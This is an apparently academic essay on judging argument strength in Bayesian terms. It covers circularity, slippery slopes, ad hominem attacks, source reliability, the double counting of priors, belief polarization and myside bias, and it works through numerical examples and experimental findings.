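Merely restating a conclusion can't raise belief in it, but many arguments that look circular also contain an observation. One example is the argument that God exists because the Bible, which is God's word, says so. Another is "Electrons exist because we can see their tracks in a cloud chamber", which assumes that electrons exist by calling the tracks theirs. Hahn and Oaksford point out that science often relies on this kind of self-dependent justification. If every premise is treated as simply true or false, all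 such justification has to be rejected.

With degrees of belief, we can check whether the observation does any work. Let C be the claim "electrons exist", M the interpretation "electrons make these tracks", and e the observation that tracks appear. The interpretation can be true only if C is, so

P(e|C) = P(M|C) × P(e|M) + P(¬M|C) × P(e|¬M)

P(e|¬C) = P(e|¬M)

Suppose a physicist thinks that if electrons exist (C), there is a 90% chance that they make tracks of a certain kind. If electrons make such tracks, the tracks are certain to appear (e). If electrons don't make them, or don't exist, there is still a 10% chance that such tracks appear. P(e|C) is then 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91 and P(e|¬C) is 0.1, so the likelihood ratio is 9.1. Someone whose prior probability that electrons exist is 0.5 should raise it to 0.90 after seeing the tracks.

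For the Bible, the figures are the same except that the rater thinks there is a 90% chance that people would have written such a book without God's involvement. The ratio is then 0.99/0.9, or 1.1, and a prior of 0.5 rises only to 0.52. Both arguments are circular in the same way, but they differ in how well something else could explain the observation. A believer and an atheist can discuss that without first agreeing on whether God exists.

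Belief in the interpretation rises along with belief in the claim. The physicist's probability that electrons make the tracks was 0.45 before the observation and is 0.89 after it. Treating this more credible interpretation as a new reason to believe in electrons would count the same evidence twice.

The calculation also assumes that the physicist has some basis for the 10% figure other than a belief in electrons. Without one, the argument is circular again. The philosopher Sgaravatti holds that whether an argument is circular depends on a person's evidence. It is circular for anyone who could not justifiably believe its premises without already justifiably believing its conclusion. The argument may therefore not be circular for a physicist who has tested the chamber with other particles, but it may be for a student who has only read the sentence in a textbook.

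So a competent rater needs to know what else could have produced the observation, and whether anything supports the premises apart from the conclusion. If a rubric excludes such knowledge, the rater can only look at form. Both arguments are valid once their interpretations count as premises, so a rater scoring validity would pass both, and a rater penalising every circular argument would fail both.

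### Slippery slopes

A slippery slope argument opposes a proposal on the grounds that it would lead to something worse. Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2006) use the term more narrowly in *The Slippery Slope Argument*, for cases where adopting the proposal would lead people to accept an outcome they now reject. For example, an opponent of legal cannabis might fear that it would make people more accepting of cocaine too.

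Such an argument is about what to do, so its strength depends on values as well as probabilities. Hahn and Oaksford separate the two with pairs of examples. "Legalising cocaine will lead to an increase in heroin consumption" seems stronger than the same warning about cannabis, because the outcome is more probable. The warning that legal cannabis will increase heroin use also seems stronger than the warning that it will increase "listening to reggae music", even if both outcomes are equally likely, because more heroin use is much worse.

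Decision theory, which says how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, combines probability and badness by multiplication. If A is the proposal and B the feared outcome, the expected harm that the argument identifies is

[P(B|A) − P(B|¬A)] × badness of B

The subtraction is needed because B might happen even if nobody adopts A. Suppose A would raise the chance of B from 2% to 7%, and B would be 100 units bad on some agreed scale. Adopting A then adds 0.05 × 100 = 5 units of expected harm. A rater who thinks A would do 10 units of good should still support it, and one who thinks it would do 3 should oppose it. Both should give the argument the same weight, because how much they like A should affect their final decision but not their score for the argument.

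Corner and colleagues had 60 psychology undergraduates each rate four arguments, varying how probable the predicted outcome was and how bad it was. One argument was that legalising voluntary euthanasia would lead either to an increase in "medical murder" or, in the milder version, to other patients feeling that their lives were less worthwhile. In the probable version, doctors would struggle to draw up clear guidelines, while in the improbable one, most hospital patients were unconcerned by the idea. The other three arguments were about identity cards, newspaper deliveries to a small shop, and an end to postal deliveries at houses with vicious dogs.

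Both probability and badness raised the ratings, which were highest when the outcome was probable and very bad and lowest when it was neither. But if participants were multiplying the two factors, badness should also matter more when the outcome is probable. For example, raising the badness from 5 to 10 units adds 3 units of expected harm if the chance is 60%, but only 1 if it is 20%. The experiment did not find a significant effect of this kind, so on its results alone, participants could have been adding the factors instead. The researchers attributed the missing effect to the small sample and reported finding it in later work.

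Textbooks might still be right that the first step in a slippery slope argument rarely leads to the predicted outcome. Corner and colleagues answer that everyday categories have vague edges, and that accepting a case near the edge makes the next case easier to accept. In another experiment, 60 undergraduates considered a fictional dispute over which areas of Finland deserved protection for having many animal species. Areas with 224 and 259 species qualified, and areas with 114 and 149 did not. Some participants learned that an area with 194 species had also qualified, and others learned the same about an area with 218. All then considered an area with 179, which is closer to 194 than to 149 but closer to 149 than to 218. Some participants decided whether it qualified, and others rated a slippery slope argument about it. The researchers identify the stretching of a category from one case to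 the next as a mechanism that could make some slippery slope arguments sound.

A rater therefore has to draw on beliefs about how institutions and people behave after a first step, and judge how bad the outcome would be. Raters who agree on every fact may still disagree about how bad it would be, so a rubric's author may want to state which values to use. If the rubric banned value judgments instead, raters would have to treat the warning about reggae as being as strong as the one about heroin, and if it also banned causal knowledge, they would have nothing left to assess.

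### Attacks on the speaker and appeals to authority

An ad hominem argument attacks the person who makes a claim, and an appeal to authority relies on that person's standing. In Hahn and colleagues' model of source reliability, both cite facts about the speaker that change the likelihood ratio of the speaker's testimony. Textbooks have traditionally called both fallacies because such facts don't make a statement true or false. If a toxicologist would call a drug safe 90% of the time when it is safe and 10% of the time when it is not, the endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 9. If an actor would endorse the drug for a fee whether or not it is safe, the ratio is 1.

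Oaksford and Hahn (2013), in *Why Are We Convinced by the Ad Hominem Argument?*, compare two attacks. In one, a woman recommends investing in her company, and someone points out that she is a sociopath. In the other, a doctor advises a patient to stop smoking, and someone objects that the doctor smokes. Suppose that listeners are at first almost certain that the speaker is reliable, that the attack lowers this probability to one half, and that an unreliable speaker is equally likely to assert or deny the claim, whether or not it is true. An investor whose prior belief in the claim is 0.5 should raise it to 0.995 after the recommendation and lower it to 0.75 after the attack. A patient who was already 80% sure that she should stop smoking should raise her belief to 0.999 after the advice and lower it only to 0.92 after the attack.

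Oaksford and Hahn use this to explain why the attack on the doctor seems weaker. But both attacks cut the likelihood ratio of the advice from 199 to 3, and the drops in belief differ only because of the prior. On these figures, a rater scoring support should mark the two attacks equally. A better reason for marking down the attack on the doctor is that doctors who smoke may know the dangers as well as anyone, so the habit barely affects their reliability on this subject.

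In their experiment, 32 psychology undergraduates read dialogues about an absent speaker. In one, A says after listening to him that Ford cars might drive better. B replies, "He doesn't know the first thing about cars." Participants rated how convinced A should be after this attack and, in a separate part of the booklet, how convinced A had been before it. Across several topics, the average rating fell from 0.71 to 0.52 when A strongly believed the claim, and from 0.53 to 0.37 when A thought it merely possible.

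The Bayesian model accounted for 96% of the variation in the eight averages that the researchers fitted, but much of that fit came from adjusting four priors by hand to match the data.

*Rational argument, rational inference* describes a harder test that Harris, Hsu and Madsen ran in 2012. Participants read five dialogues in which B objects to something because of its connection with Hitler. Four were about policies Hitler had supposedly adopted, on transport, economics, a religion and smoking in parks. The fifth was about one of Hitler's favourite films, which B considered unsuitable for children. Participants rated how convinced A should be that the policy was good or the film suitable. They then estimated what proportion of good policies and what proportion of bad policies Hitler had been responsible for, and answered matching questions about the film.

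These estimates supply the likelihood ratio directly. Someone who thinks that Hitler was responsible for 10% of good policies of some kind and 30% of bad ones should treat his involvement as evidence that a policy is bad, with a likelihood ratio of 3. If they initially gave the policy a 0.5 probability of being good, that should fall to 0.25. These predictions accounted for 92% of the variation between the five topics, with no free parameters. That is much better evidence than the 96% from the study of Ford cars, although it concerns group averages. The weaker correlation in the study of faint praise suggests that individual raters follow the calculation much more loosely.

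Here the rater needs a belief about how strongly this source's statements on this subject depend on the truth. That belief matters most when the argument relies on trust in the speaker, and hardly at all when the speaker sets out a proof that the rater can check. If a rubric forbade raters to consider the source, they would have to give the toxicologist's word no more weight than the actor's.

### Fallacies as broken rules of discussion

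The argumentation theorists Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst developed a rival account called pragma-dialectics. On their view, a fallacy is a move that breaks a rule of reasonable discussion. Their ideal is the critical discussion, in which people try to resolve a disagreement by exchanging arguments. Its stages include confrontation, where the parties establish where they differ, and argumentation, where they defend their positions. Under the "freedom rule", neither party may stop the other from putting forward a view or questioning one.

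A remark can be fair at one stage of a discussion and fallacious at another. If a doctor says that smoking is harmful and a listener dismisses the claim at once because the doctor smokes, the discussion can't begin. But if a friend defends the claim by citing that doctor, the listener may reasonably ask whether the doctor is a good authority.

Van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels tested in 2009 whether ordinary people recognise such violations. Oaksford and Hahn report that participants rated personal attacks that broke the freedom rule as less reasonable than a control argument that did not. They rated direct abuse as least reasonable, followed by suggestions of a hidden interest and then charges of hypocrisy. They also judged the attacks more harshly in scientific discussions than in domestic or political ones, which suggests they were not only reacting to rudeness.

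Oaksford and Hahn object that the rules can't explain differences between arguments of the same type at the same stage. In their example, a candidate moralises about the family, and the attack that he cheats on his wife is more convincing than the attack that someone once saw him arguing with her, although the setting and the kind of attack are identical. In their own experiment, attacks that broke the freedom rule were overall about as convincing as a control that did not. With 32 participants and one example of each kind, this is weak evidence that the rule makes no difference, and a smaller trend among the three attacks did follow their rated reasonableness. *Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem* later used a version of the 2009 test that measured changes in belief. It found people extremely sensitive to whether an attack was relevant, and its results do not fit the pragma-dialectical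 account.

Part of this dispute is about which question to ask. Van Eemeren and colleagues asked how reasonable a move was, while Oaksford and Hahn asked how convinced a listener should be. The pragma-dialecticians accept that a listener's original attitude and the speaker's credibility affect persuasion, but they judge reasonableness separately from both, so a reasonable argument can fail to persuade its audience.

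The disagreement is harder to dissolve for arguments from ignorance. A procedural explanation of the ghost argument's flaw is that it shifts the burden of proof, because people who assert that ghosts exist should defend the claim instead of asking others to refute it. Hahn and Oaksford call this kind of explanation vacuous in practice. Someone who argues that a drug is safe because fifty good trials found no harm has met the burden, while someone who argues that ghosts exist because no one has disproved them has not. We can tell these cases apart only if we have already judged that one argument is strong and the other weak, so the rule about burdens can't supply that judgment.

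Likelihood ratios can't replace rules of discussion. Hahn and Oaksford accept that procedural rules remain necessary because the strongest argument may never be heard if one side shouts the other down. *Rational argument, rational inference* describes the two kinds of standard as complementary, because weak evidence and a refusal to let someone speak are different faults.

A rater judging conduct by pragma-dialectical rules may use knowledge of the setting, the stage of the discussion and what each party has committed to defending, but should ignore whether the conclusion is probable. A rater judging support by Bayesian standards may use any belief that bears on the likelihood ratio, including beliefs about the speaker, but should ignore the prior for the conclusion unless the question is how convinced a listener should end up. Someone who interrupts the sociopath's first sentence to expose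 her could therefore deserve a low mark for conduct and a high one for support.

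## May disbelief in a conclusion count against the evidence for it?

People often judge how reliable a speaker is by whether they can believe what the speaker says, so it is hard to take reliability into account without also using the prior for the conclusion. The blogger Scott Alexander gives an example in *Confirmation Bias As Misfire Of Normal Bayesian Reasoning* (Slate Star Codex, 2020). A friend in Berkeley tells him she saw a coyote walk by her house. Coyotes live in the hills outside the city, so he believes her. If the same friend said she had seen a polar bear, he would assume she was mistaken, lying or hallucinating.

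Both reports come from the same person and offer the same kind of evidence, yet Alexander accepts only the one that fits what he already thinks. He asks how this differs from an opponent of vaccines rejecting any information that challenges their view. He answers that both are attempts at normal reasoning, but the opponent of vaccines has a very strong prior for something false and gives new evidence too little weight. Alexander should conclude that his friend is probably wrong about the polar bear, but also be slightly less sure that there are no polar bears loose in Berkeley.

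### Judging a source by what it says

How much less sure he should be depends on how reliable the friend is. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian networks and the problem of unreliable instruments*, give a simple model that works for people as well as for instruments. A source is either fully reliable or fully unreliable. A reliable source asserts a claim if it is true and never if it is false. An unreliable source asserts it with some fixed probability a, whether or not it is true. If r is the probability that the source is reliable, then

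P(report|C) = r + (1 − r) × a

P(report|¬C) = (1 − r) × a

Suppose Alexander thinks his friend is reliable with probability 0.8, and that an unreliable friend would report a polar bear half the time, whether or not there is one. The probability of the report is then 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 if there is a bear and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 if there is not, so its likelihood ratio is 9. If his prior for the bear is 0.01, the report raises his odds from 1:99 to 9:99, which is a probability of about 0.083.

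The report should also change his opinion of the friend. Imagine 1,000 occasions with these probabilities:

| | Occasions | Reports of a bear |
|---|---|---|
| Bear, friend reliable | 8 | 8 |
| Bear, friend unreliable | 2 | 1 |
| No bear, friend reliable | 792 | 0 |
| No bear, friend unreliable | 198 | 99 |

Of the 108 reports, 9 are true and 8 come from a reliable friend. The probability of a bear is 9/108, or 0.083 as before, and the probability that the friend is reliable is 8/108, or 0.074. Alexander should be about eight times as confident of the bear as he was, and should have lost nearly all his trust in the friend. If his prior for the coyote is 0.7, the same calculation raises his belief in the coyote to 0.95 and his trust in the friend to 0.85.

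The assumption that an unreliable friend would report a polar bear half the time is unrealistic and affects the result. In this model, an assertion lowers trust only if the claim's prior probability is lower than the probability that an unreliable source would assert it, so improbability alone is not enough. Suppose a newspaper prints the winning number of a lottery with a million tickets. That number had a one-in-a-million chance of winning, but a newspaper that made up a number at random would have had the same chance of printing it. Readers who thought the newspaper was 80% likely to be reliable should still think so, and should be 80% sure of the number. A report of a polar bear is different because jokes and hallucinations about polar bears are probably more common in Berkeley than polar bears are.

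The model also assumes that the rater's initial trust in the source is independent of the claim. Bovens and Hartmann consider this plausible as long as the reasons for trusting the source don't depend on whether the claim is true. A rater who expects a recession, and starts out trusting an economist because she predicts one, violates this assumption.

Hahn and colleagues point out that a source's partial reliability limits how far it can change belief, however strong the evidence it passes on. If the friend added that a zoologist had identified the bear from its DNA, the likelihood ratio still couldn't exceed 9, provided an unreliable friend would say this just as readily. In one of their experiments, 97 sixth-form students rated how convinced a listener should be by arguments such as one that a drug was safe. The speaker cited either one experiment or fifty, and had read about them either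 in the journal *Science* or in a circular email. Ratings were higher for fifty experiments and for *Science*, and the two together raised ratings by more than the sum of their separate effects, as the model predicts.

### Counting the disbelief twice

After deciding that his friend is probably unreliable, Alexander might reevaluate her report. With trust at 0.074, the report has a probability of 0.54 if there is a bear and 0.46 if there is not. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.16, and his posterior is 0.012 instead of 0.083. This counts the improbability of a bear twice, since the prior of 0.01 already includes it and it is the only reason his trust fell to 0.074.

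The mistake is easy to make because 0.074 is the correct probability that the friend is reliable now that she has said this. The likelihood ratio, however, requires the trust he had in her before she spoke. Once she has spoken, her reliability is no longer independent of whether there is a bear. If there is a bear, the probability that she is reliable is 8/9, and if there isn't, it is 0. Because 0.074 is a weighted average of the two, using it in both the numerator and the denominator discards the difference between them.

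Double counting makes the likelihood ratio depend on the prior. With these figures for the friend, the recomputed ratio is always 1 plus 16 times the prior:

| Prior | Correct ratio | Correct posterior | Trust after the report | Recomputed ratio | Resulting posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9 | 0.083 | 0.074 | 1.16 | 0.012 |
| 0.10 | 9 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 2.6 | 0.22 |
| 0.50 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 9 | 0.90 |
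| 0.99 | 9 | 0.999 | 0.89 | 16.8 | 0.999 |

Raters with these four priors who initially agree about the friend's reliability should all give her report the same score for support. If they double count their priors, those who already believe the claim will score the report higher than those who don't. Double counting will also make raters slow to correct a mistaken prior. Suppose several friends, all as reliable as the first, independently report the bear. A rater who starts at 0.01 should reach 0.88 after three reports. One who recomputes the ratio each time will reach only 0.017, and will need ten reports to think a bear more likely than not.

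In *Distrust in Experts and the Origins of Disagreement*, Hsiaw and Cheng (2016) describe a mistake they call "pre-screening", in which people use an expert's statements to judge the expert's credibility, then use that judgment to decide how much weight the same statements deserve. In their model, people with the same priors and the same information can disagree about both the expert and the facts, for instance because they heard from several experts in a different order. In *The impact of misinformation on consumer choices*, Knapp and Stelzeneder say that a shopper who sees possibly fake reviews must first judge their credibility and then update. This order is safe only if the shopper doesn't count their prior opinion of the product in both steps.

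A rating that looks like double counting can have another cause. Kahan (2016) notes that people who credit evidence because it suits their political identity will seem to derive the likelihood ratio from their priors, when their identity is responsible for both.

Alexander may use his lowered trust in his friend to judge her other claims. Suppose she then says that a tree has fallen across her street, and his prior for this is 0.5. He should raise it only to 0.54, whereas he would have raised it to 0.90 before she reported the polar bear. If he looks and finds the tree, his trust in her should rise to 0.14 and his probability for the bear to 0.15. This assumes that she is reliable about both the bear and the tree or about neither, which is reasonable if she may be hallucinating, but not if she is just bad at identifying animals.

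People do seem to carry their distrust over to other claims. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, ran an experiment in which 416 people read about speakers such as Michael, a nurse. Some read that Michael had recommended plenty of fluids for a severe cough, and others that he had recommended valium. Both groups then read his claim that a new medicine could prevent heart attacks and strokes. Across several such stories, participants found the second claim more convincing when the first had been expected, by 0.64 points on a scale from 0 to 10, though nobody had mentioned reliability to them. Two other experiments asked about reliability directly. Expected claims raised the speaker's rated reliability by about half a point in both, but unexpected claims clearly lowered it in only one.

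Collins and colleagues also found that when a claim came from an unreliable source, such as a drug addict giving medical advice, participants believed it less than they had before they knew who was making it. Belief fell by 0.7 points in one experiment and 1.7 in another. Bovens and Hartmann's model can't explain this, because it treats unreliable sources as asserting things at random, which should leave belief unchanged. The results fit better with a model by Olsson and Angere in which sources can be systematically wrong, like a used-car dealer whose praise for one car is a reason to prefer another. Claveau, in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, also criticises treating unreliable sources as random. A different model would change the ratio, but raters would still have to calculate it from how much they trusted the source before they heard the claim.

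### Judging a study by its result

Scientists face a similar question when a study contradicts something they have good reason to believe. The psychologist Jonathan Koehler found in experiments that scientists gave higher ratings to studies whose results they agreed with. He also argued formally in 1993 that agreement with a well-founded belief can indicate a study's quality.

A simple version of the argument assumes that good studies reach the right answer more often than poor ones. Let g be the probability that a good study gets the right answer, b the probability that a poor one does, and p the rater's probability for the answer they favour. If these success rates are the same whichever answer is right, then

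P(study agrees with rater|good) − P(study agrees with rater|poor) = (g − b) × (2p − 1)

This is positive whenever g is greater than b and p is greater than 0.5. In that case, a study's agreement with the rater raises the rater's probability that the study is good, and disagreement lowers it.

Ben is 90% sure that a drug is harmful, and he reads a study that finds it safe. Suppose good studies are right 90% of the time and poor ones 60%, and that he initially thought this study equally likely to be good or poor. Given his belief about the drug, he should expect a good study to find it safe 18% of the time and a poor one 42%. His probability that this study is good should therefore fall from 50% to 30%. If the study had found the drug harmful, that probability should have risen to 59%.

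The belief has to be well founded because the formula works for any belief above 0.5, including a false one. If Ben got his 90% from a rumour spread by a rival manufacturer and the drug is safe, he will tend to mistake good studies for poor ones. The argument also applies only to aspects of quality that the rater cannot check. A trial with twelve patients and no control group has those weaknesses whatever it found. Ben can learn something from the result about hidden faults, such as contaminated samples or invented data, but it should not change his mark for a method that the paper describes in full.

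Ben also should not use the lower estimate of quality to weigh the result again. A study with an even chance of being good or poor is right 75% of the time, so its result has a likelihood ratio of 3, and his probability that the drug is safe should rise from 0.10 to 0.25. If he recomputed the ratio with the study's quality at 0.30, it would drop to 2.2, and his probability would rise only to 0.20.

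### Reasoning back to the premises

Disbelief in a conclusion can also count against the premises. If an argument is valid, its conclusion is true whenever all its premises are, so the probability that all the premises are true cannot be higher than the probability of the conclusion. Someone who gives the conclusion a probability of 0.05 must therefore give a probability of at most 0.05 to all the premises being true. If there are two premises, at least one must have a probability of 0.525 or less.

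The philosopher G. E. Moore used this kind of reasoning against scepticism. David Hume's principles about knowledge seem to imply that nobody can know that material objects exist. In lectures given in 1910 and 1911, Moore replied that he did know that the pencil in front of him existed, so at least one of Hume's principles had to be false. He drew this conclusion because he was more certain that the pencil existed than he was of any philosophical principle.

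This reply depends on the sceptic's argument being valid. If it were invalid, its premises could all be true even though its conclusion was false, and Moore's certainty about the pencil would give no reason to reject any of them. A rater who rejects a premise because the conclusion is incredible should therefore lower the score for premise acceptability but not the score for validity.

The limit on the premises applies to beliefs that a person holds at the same time, and doesn't determine which of them to give up. Suppose a shopkeeper is sure that the day's takings come to $500, but she checks every receipt and they add up to $510. She should give up the $500 figure, because she has better evidence for the amounts on the receipts. Likewise, Moore's reply is only as strong as his grounds for being surer that the pencil exists than that Hume's principles are true.

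When disbelief in a conclusion lowers belief in the premises, it need not lower belief in each equally. *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (Dorling, 1982) argues that when evidence bears only on several hypotheses taken together, probability theory determines how far belief in each should change. Suppose a rater gives a probability of 0.6 to "every drug that passes this test is safe" and 0.9 to "this drug passed the test", and treats the two as independent. The drug then turns out to be harmful, so the premises cannot both be true. If harm was equally likely under each remaining combination of true and false premises, the first premise, which was already less probable, should fall from 0.6 to 0.13, and the second only from 0.9 to 0.78.

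Double counting is possible here too. Suppose Ben thinks the drug is harmful, and so lowers his confidence in the premises of an argument for its safety. If he then cites the weakness of those premises as a further reason to think the drug harmful, he is using his opinion of the drug to support itself.

### How the same evidence can push people apart

In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a report never moves two listeners in opposite directions, because its likelihood ratio is at least 1 for both. Psychologists have often regarded it as a sign of irrationality when two people see the same evidence and each becomes surer of their original view. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows that this can follow from ordinary probability theory.

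In their example, a patient has either Disease 1 or Disease 2. Dr A leans towards the first and Dr B towards the second. A test shows that the patient has high cholesterol, and both doctors become more confident in their own diagnosis. This can be rational if the meaning of the test depends on the patient's blood sugar. Suppose high cholesterol has these probabilities, which both doctors accept:

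| | Low blood sugar | High blood sugar |
|---|---|---|
| Disease 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Disease 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Dr A is 90% sure that the patient's blood sugar is low. For Dr A, the result has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 under Disease 1 and 0.26 under Disease 2. This is a ratio of 2.8 in favour of Disease 1. Dr B is 90% sure that blood sugar is high, so for Dr B the ratio is 2.8 in favour of Disease 2. If Dr A initially gave Disease 1 a probability of 0.6 and Dr B gave it 0.4, Dr A should now give it 0.81 and Dr B should give it 0.19.

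The doctors read the test differently because they disagree about the patient's blood sugar, not because they disagree about the disease. If Dr A had started at 0.4 for Disease 1 but held the same view of the patient's blood sugar, the result would still have raised that probability to 0.65. A blood sugar test could settle much of the disagreement. If it came back low, both doctors would agree on a ratio of 4 for Disease 1, and their probabilities for it would become 0.86 and 0.73.

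Jern and colleagues prove that the same evidence can rationally move two people's beliefs in opposite directions only under certain conditions. If the two agree on how the evidence depends on the hypothesis, and nothing else they disagree about affects the evidence directly, their beliefs must change in the same direction. This rules out moving towards each other as well as moving apart. So it is inconsistent to hold that such convergence is sometimes rational but divergence never is.

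Jern and colleagues offer a possible explanation for a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it does not. Afterwards, supporters were more convinced that it deters crime, and opponents were less convinced. Jern and colleagues suggest that participants may have thought that researchers tend to find what they already believe, and that most researchers disagreed with them. Suppose a supporter thinks that, given this bias, a study will report a deterrent effect 40% of the time if there is one and 10% of the time if there isn't. The favourable result is then 4 times as likely if there is an effect as if there isn't, and the unfavourable result is 0.67 times as likely (0.6/0.9). Together, the two results are 2.7 times as likely if the death penalty deters crime, so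 they favour deterrence. An opponent who thinks that most researchers favour the death penalty can make the same calculation in reverse.

This explanation shows only that the participants could have been rational, since it depends on what they believed about researchers. Hahn and Harris (2014) argue more generally that when bias researchers don't know the true answer, they need to compare people's judgments with those of an optimal reasoner before calling people biased.

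Even people who care only about accuracy can polarise if they judge sources by whether those sources agree with them. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, simulated groups of 30, 60 or 90 agents who all began undecided about a claim and updated by Bayes' rule. Some agents lowered their trust in a source whenever it reported something they found improbable. Others always assumed that a source was right 66% of the time. When agents received evidence only from the world and not from each other, groups with fixed trust never polarised, but some groups that adjusted their trust ended up with members who were almost certain of opposite answers. Communication made polarisation more common, especially in larger groups. The agents who adjusted their trust were hardly more accurate than those who never did.

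## When does using a prior become a distortion?

If a rater counts disbelief twice, their likelihood ratio depends on their prior. *The Myside Bias in Argument Evaluation* (Baccini and Hartmann, 2022) proposes a model in which people's ratings routinely depend on their priors in this way, and argues that this can be rational. Myside bias is the tendency to overrate arguments for one's own view and underrate arguments against it. Psychologists have found that people with no opinion on a topic tend not to show the bias, and that people with firm opinions show more of it than people with mild ones. Baccini and Hartmann designed their model to reproduce both patterns.

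### A likelihood ratio that bends with the prior

Baccini and Hartmann write the likelihood ratio with the false case on top, so values below 1 favour the claim and values above 1 count against it:

x = P(e|¬C) / P(e|C)

A biased rater replaces x with a perceived ratio, x′:

x′ = x × 2(1 − b)^γ / [b^γ + (1 − b)^γ]

Here b is the rater's prior for the claim, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly the prior affects the ratio. For a rater with no leaning, b is 0.5 and x′ equals x.

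Suppose γ is 0.5 and the rater's prior, b, is 0.8. Then (1 − b)^γ is 0.45 and b^γ is 0.89, so the rater multiplies every ratio by 0.67, which makes every argument seem to support the claim more than it does.

| Argument | x | x′ | Posterior using x | Posterior using x′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Irrelevant | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Unfavourable | 2 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

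The irrelevant argument raises the rater's belief from 0.80 to 0.86, even though the argument is just as probable if the claim is false as if it is true. A second irrelevant argument would raise the belief to 0.91 and a third to 0.96.

With the same γ, Ada, Ben and Cleo would no longer agree about the clean drug trials, which have a ratio of 4 with the true case on top. Ada, at 0.5, would still perceive 4, but Ben, at 0.1, would perceive 2.7 and Cleo, at 0.9, would perceive 8.

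The order of the arguments matters too. A rater who starts at 0.5 and hears a favourable argument with x = 0.5 moves to 0.67. An unfavourable argument with x = 2 should then cancel it exactly, but because the rater now leans towards the claim, they perceive the ratio as 1.66 and end at 0.55. If the unfavourable argument comes first, the rater ends at 0.46. Bayes' rule gives 0.5 in both cases, but with such raters a lawyer or debater would benefit from speaking first.

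The formula also treats a claim and its denial differently. Suppose a rater is 99% sure that a drug is safe. For the same evidence about the same drug, the rater multiplies the ratio in favour of safety by 5.5 when the claim under discussion is "the drug is safe", but by only 1.8 when it is "the drug is unsafe".

These features don't count against the model as a description, since people may well reason this badly. But Baccini and Hartmann acknowledge that the description is open to question. The psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber hold that people can recognise good arguments from others even when they challenge their own view, which would mean the prior doesn't directly affect their ratings.

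### Does the argument teach the rater something else?

To defend x′ as rational, Baccini and Hartmann suggest that an argument prompts the rater to check whether the claim fits their background beliefs. The rater then learns both the argument, e, and the fit, f. If e and f are independent once we know whether the claim is true, their ratios multiply:

combined ratio = x × P(f|¬C) / P(f|C)

Baccini and Hartmann set P(f|C) to ½[b^γ + (1 − b)^γ] and P(f|¬C) to (1 − b)^γ, which makes the combined ratio equal to x′. For the rater with a prior of 0.8, the claim has a 0.67 probability of fitting if it is true and 0.45 if it is false, so learning that it fits is evidence that it is true. The apparent bias results from applying Bayes' rule to two pieces of evidence.

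One worry is that the rater has already used fit with background beliefs to arrive at the prior. Baccini and Hartmann grant that such fit helps to set the prior, but say they are concerned with fit in the light of the new argument. Cleo's prior of 0.9, for example, rests on years of prescribing similar drugs. If the trial report reminds her of patient records she had forgotten, she has new evidence and should use it, but she has nothing to add if it only reminds her that she has always thought these drugs safe.

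The formula doesn't distinguish between these cases, because the size of the boost depends only on b and γ. The boost is the same whether Cleo remembers a thousand records or none, and whether the argument is about the drug or the weather. The formula also applies the boost again for every argument, although Cleo can learn only once that a claim fits what she already believes.

The defence works even less well for doubters. Baccini and Hartmann assume at the start that fitting a person's other beliefs should make a claim more probable. But for Ben, whose prior is 0.1, their formulas give fit a probability of 0.63 if the drug is safe and 0.95 if it is not. Learning that "the drug is safe" fits his other beliefs would therefore lower his confidence in it from 0.10 to 0.07, and learning that it doesn't fit would raise it to 0.44. They justify the numbers by saying that someone who doubts a claim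 expects it to fit less well if it is true, which is hard to reconcile with their assumption that fit is a sign of truth.

Even if the rater learns about fit, the argument itself provides no more support than before. On Baccini and Hartmann's assumptions, the combined ratio is the product of x, which comes from the argument, and a second factor, which comes from the fit. Cleo may use both factors when she reports the probability that the drug is safe. But under a rubric for how much the argument supports that conclusion, she should report only x.

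### Looking harder at unwelcome evidence

A prior can also influence a rating by affecting how closely the rater reads. Thomas Kelly, in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008), imagines two ways Cebes, who doesn't believe in immortal souls, might reject Socrates' argument for them. In one, Cebes reasons that the conclusion is false, so the argument must have a flaw somewhere. In the other, his disbelief makes him read the argument more closely than he otherwise would, and he finds that Socrates has used a word in two senses.

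Cebes rejects the argument in both cases, and in both he would have accepted it if he hadn't already disbelieved the conclusion. Kelly considers only the second response generally legitimate. There, Cebes rejects the argument because of the ambiguity, which would be just as good a reason if a believer in souls had found it.

The first response resembles a puzzle that Kelly takes from the philosopher Saul Kripke. If I am justified in believing that the death penalty deters murder, I seem to be justified in believing that any evidence to the contrary is misleading, and so in ignoring it. Gilbert Harman answers that new evidence may remove my justification for the original belief, and with it my reason for calling the evidence misleading. Kelly adds that a person who ignored contrary evidence in this way would end up with opposite beliefs depending on which of two equally reliable authorities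 they consulted first. He assumes that the order in which evidence arrives should not affect what it is reasonable to believe. Baccini and Hartmann's biased rater violates this principle.

Kelly uses the same principle against a milder view held by Lord, Ross and Lepper, who ran the 1979 death penalty experiment. They thought people could reasonably give more credence to studies that agreed with a well-founded belief. Kelly objects that whichever evidence came first would then set the standard for the rest. A rater can judge a study's quality partly by its result without breaking the principle, provided they avoid double counting.

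According to Kelly, participants in such experiments usually pay more attention to unwelcome evidence rather than ignoring it, and they often find real faults in it. Searching for flaws gives a rater evidence even when the search finds none, though the strength of that evidence then depends on how hard the rater looked.

Suppose half of all trial reports have a serious hidden flaw. A sound trial shows no safety problem 80% of the time if the drug is safe and 20% of the time if it is unsafe. A flawed trial shows no safety problem half the time, whether or not the drug is safe. Someone who reads a flawed report carefully notices the flaw 80% of the time, and someone who reads it quickly notices it only 20% of the time.

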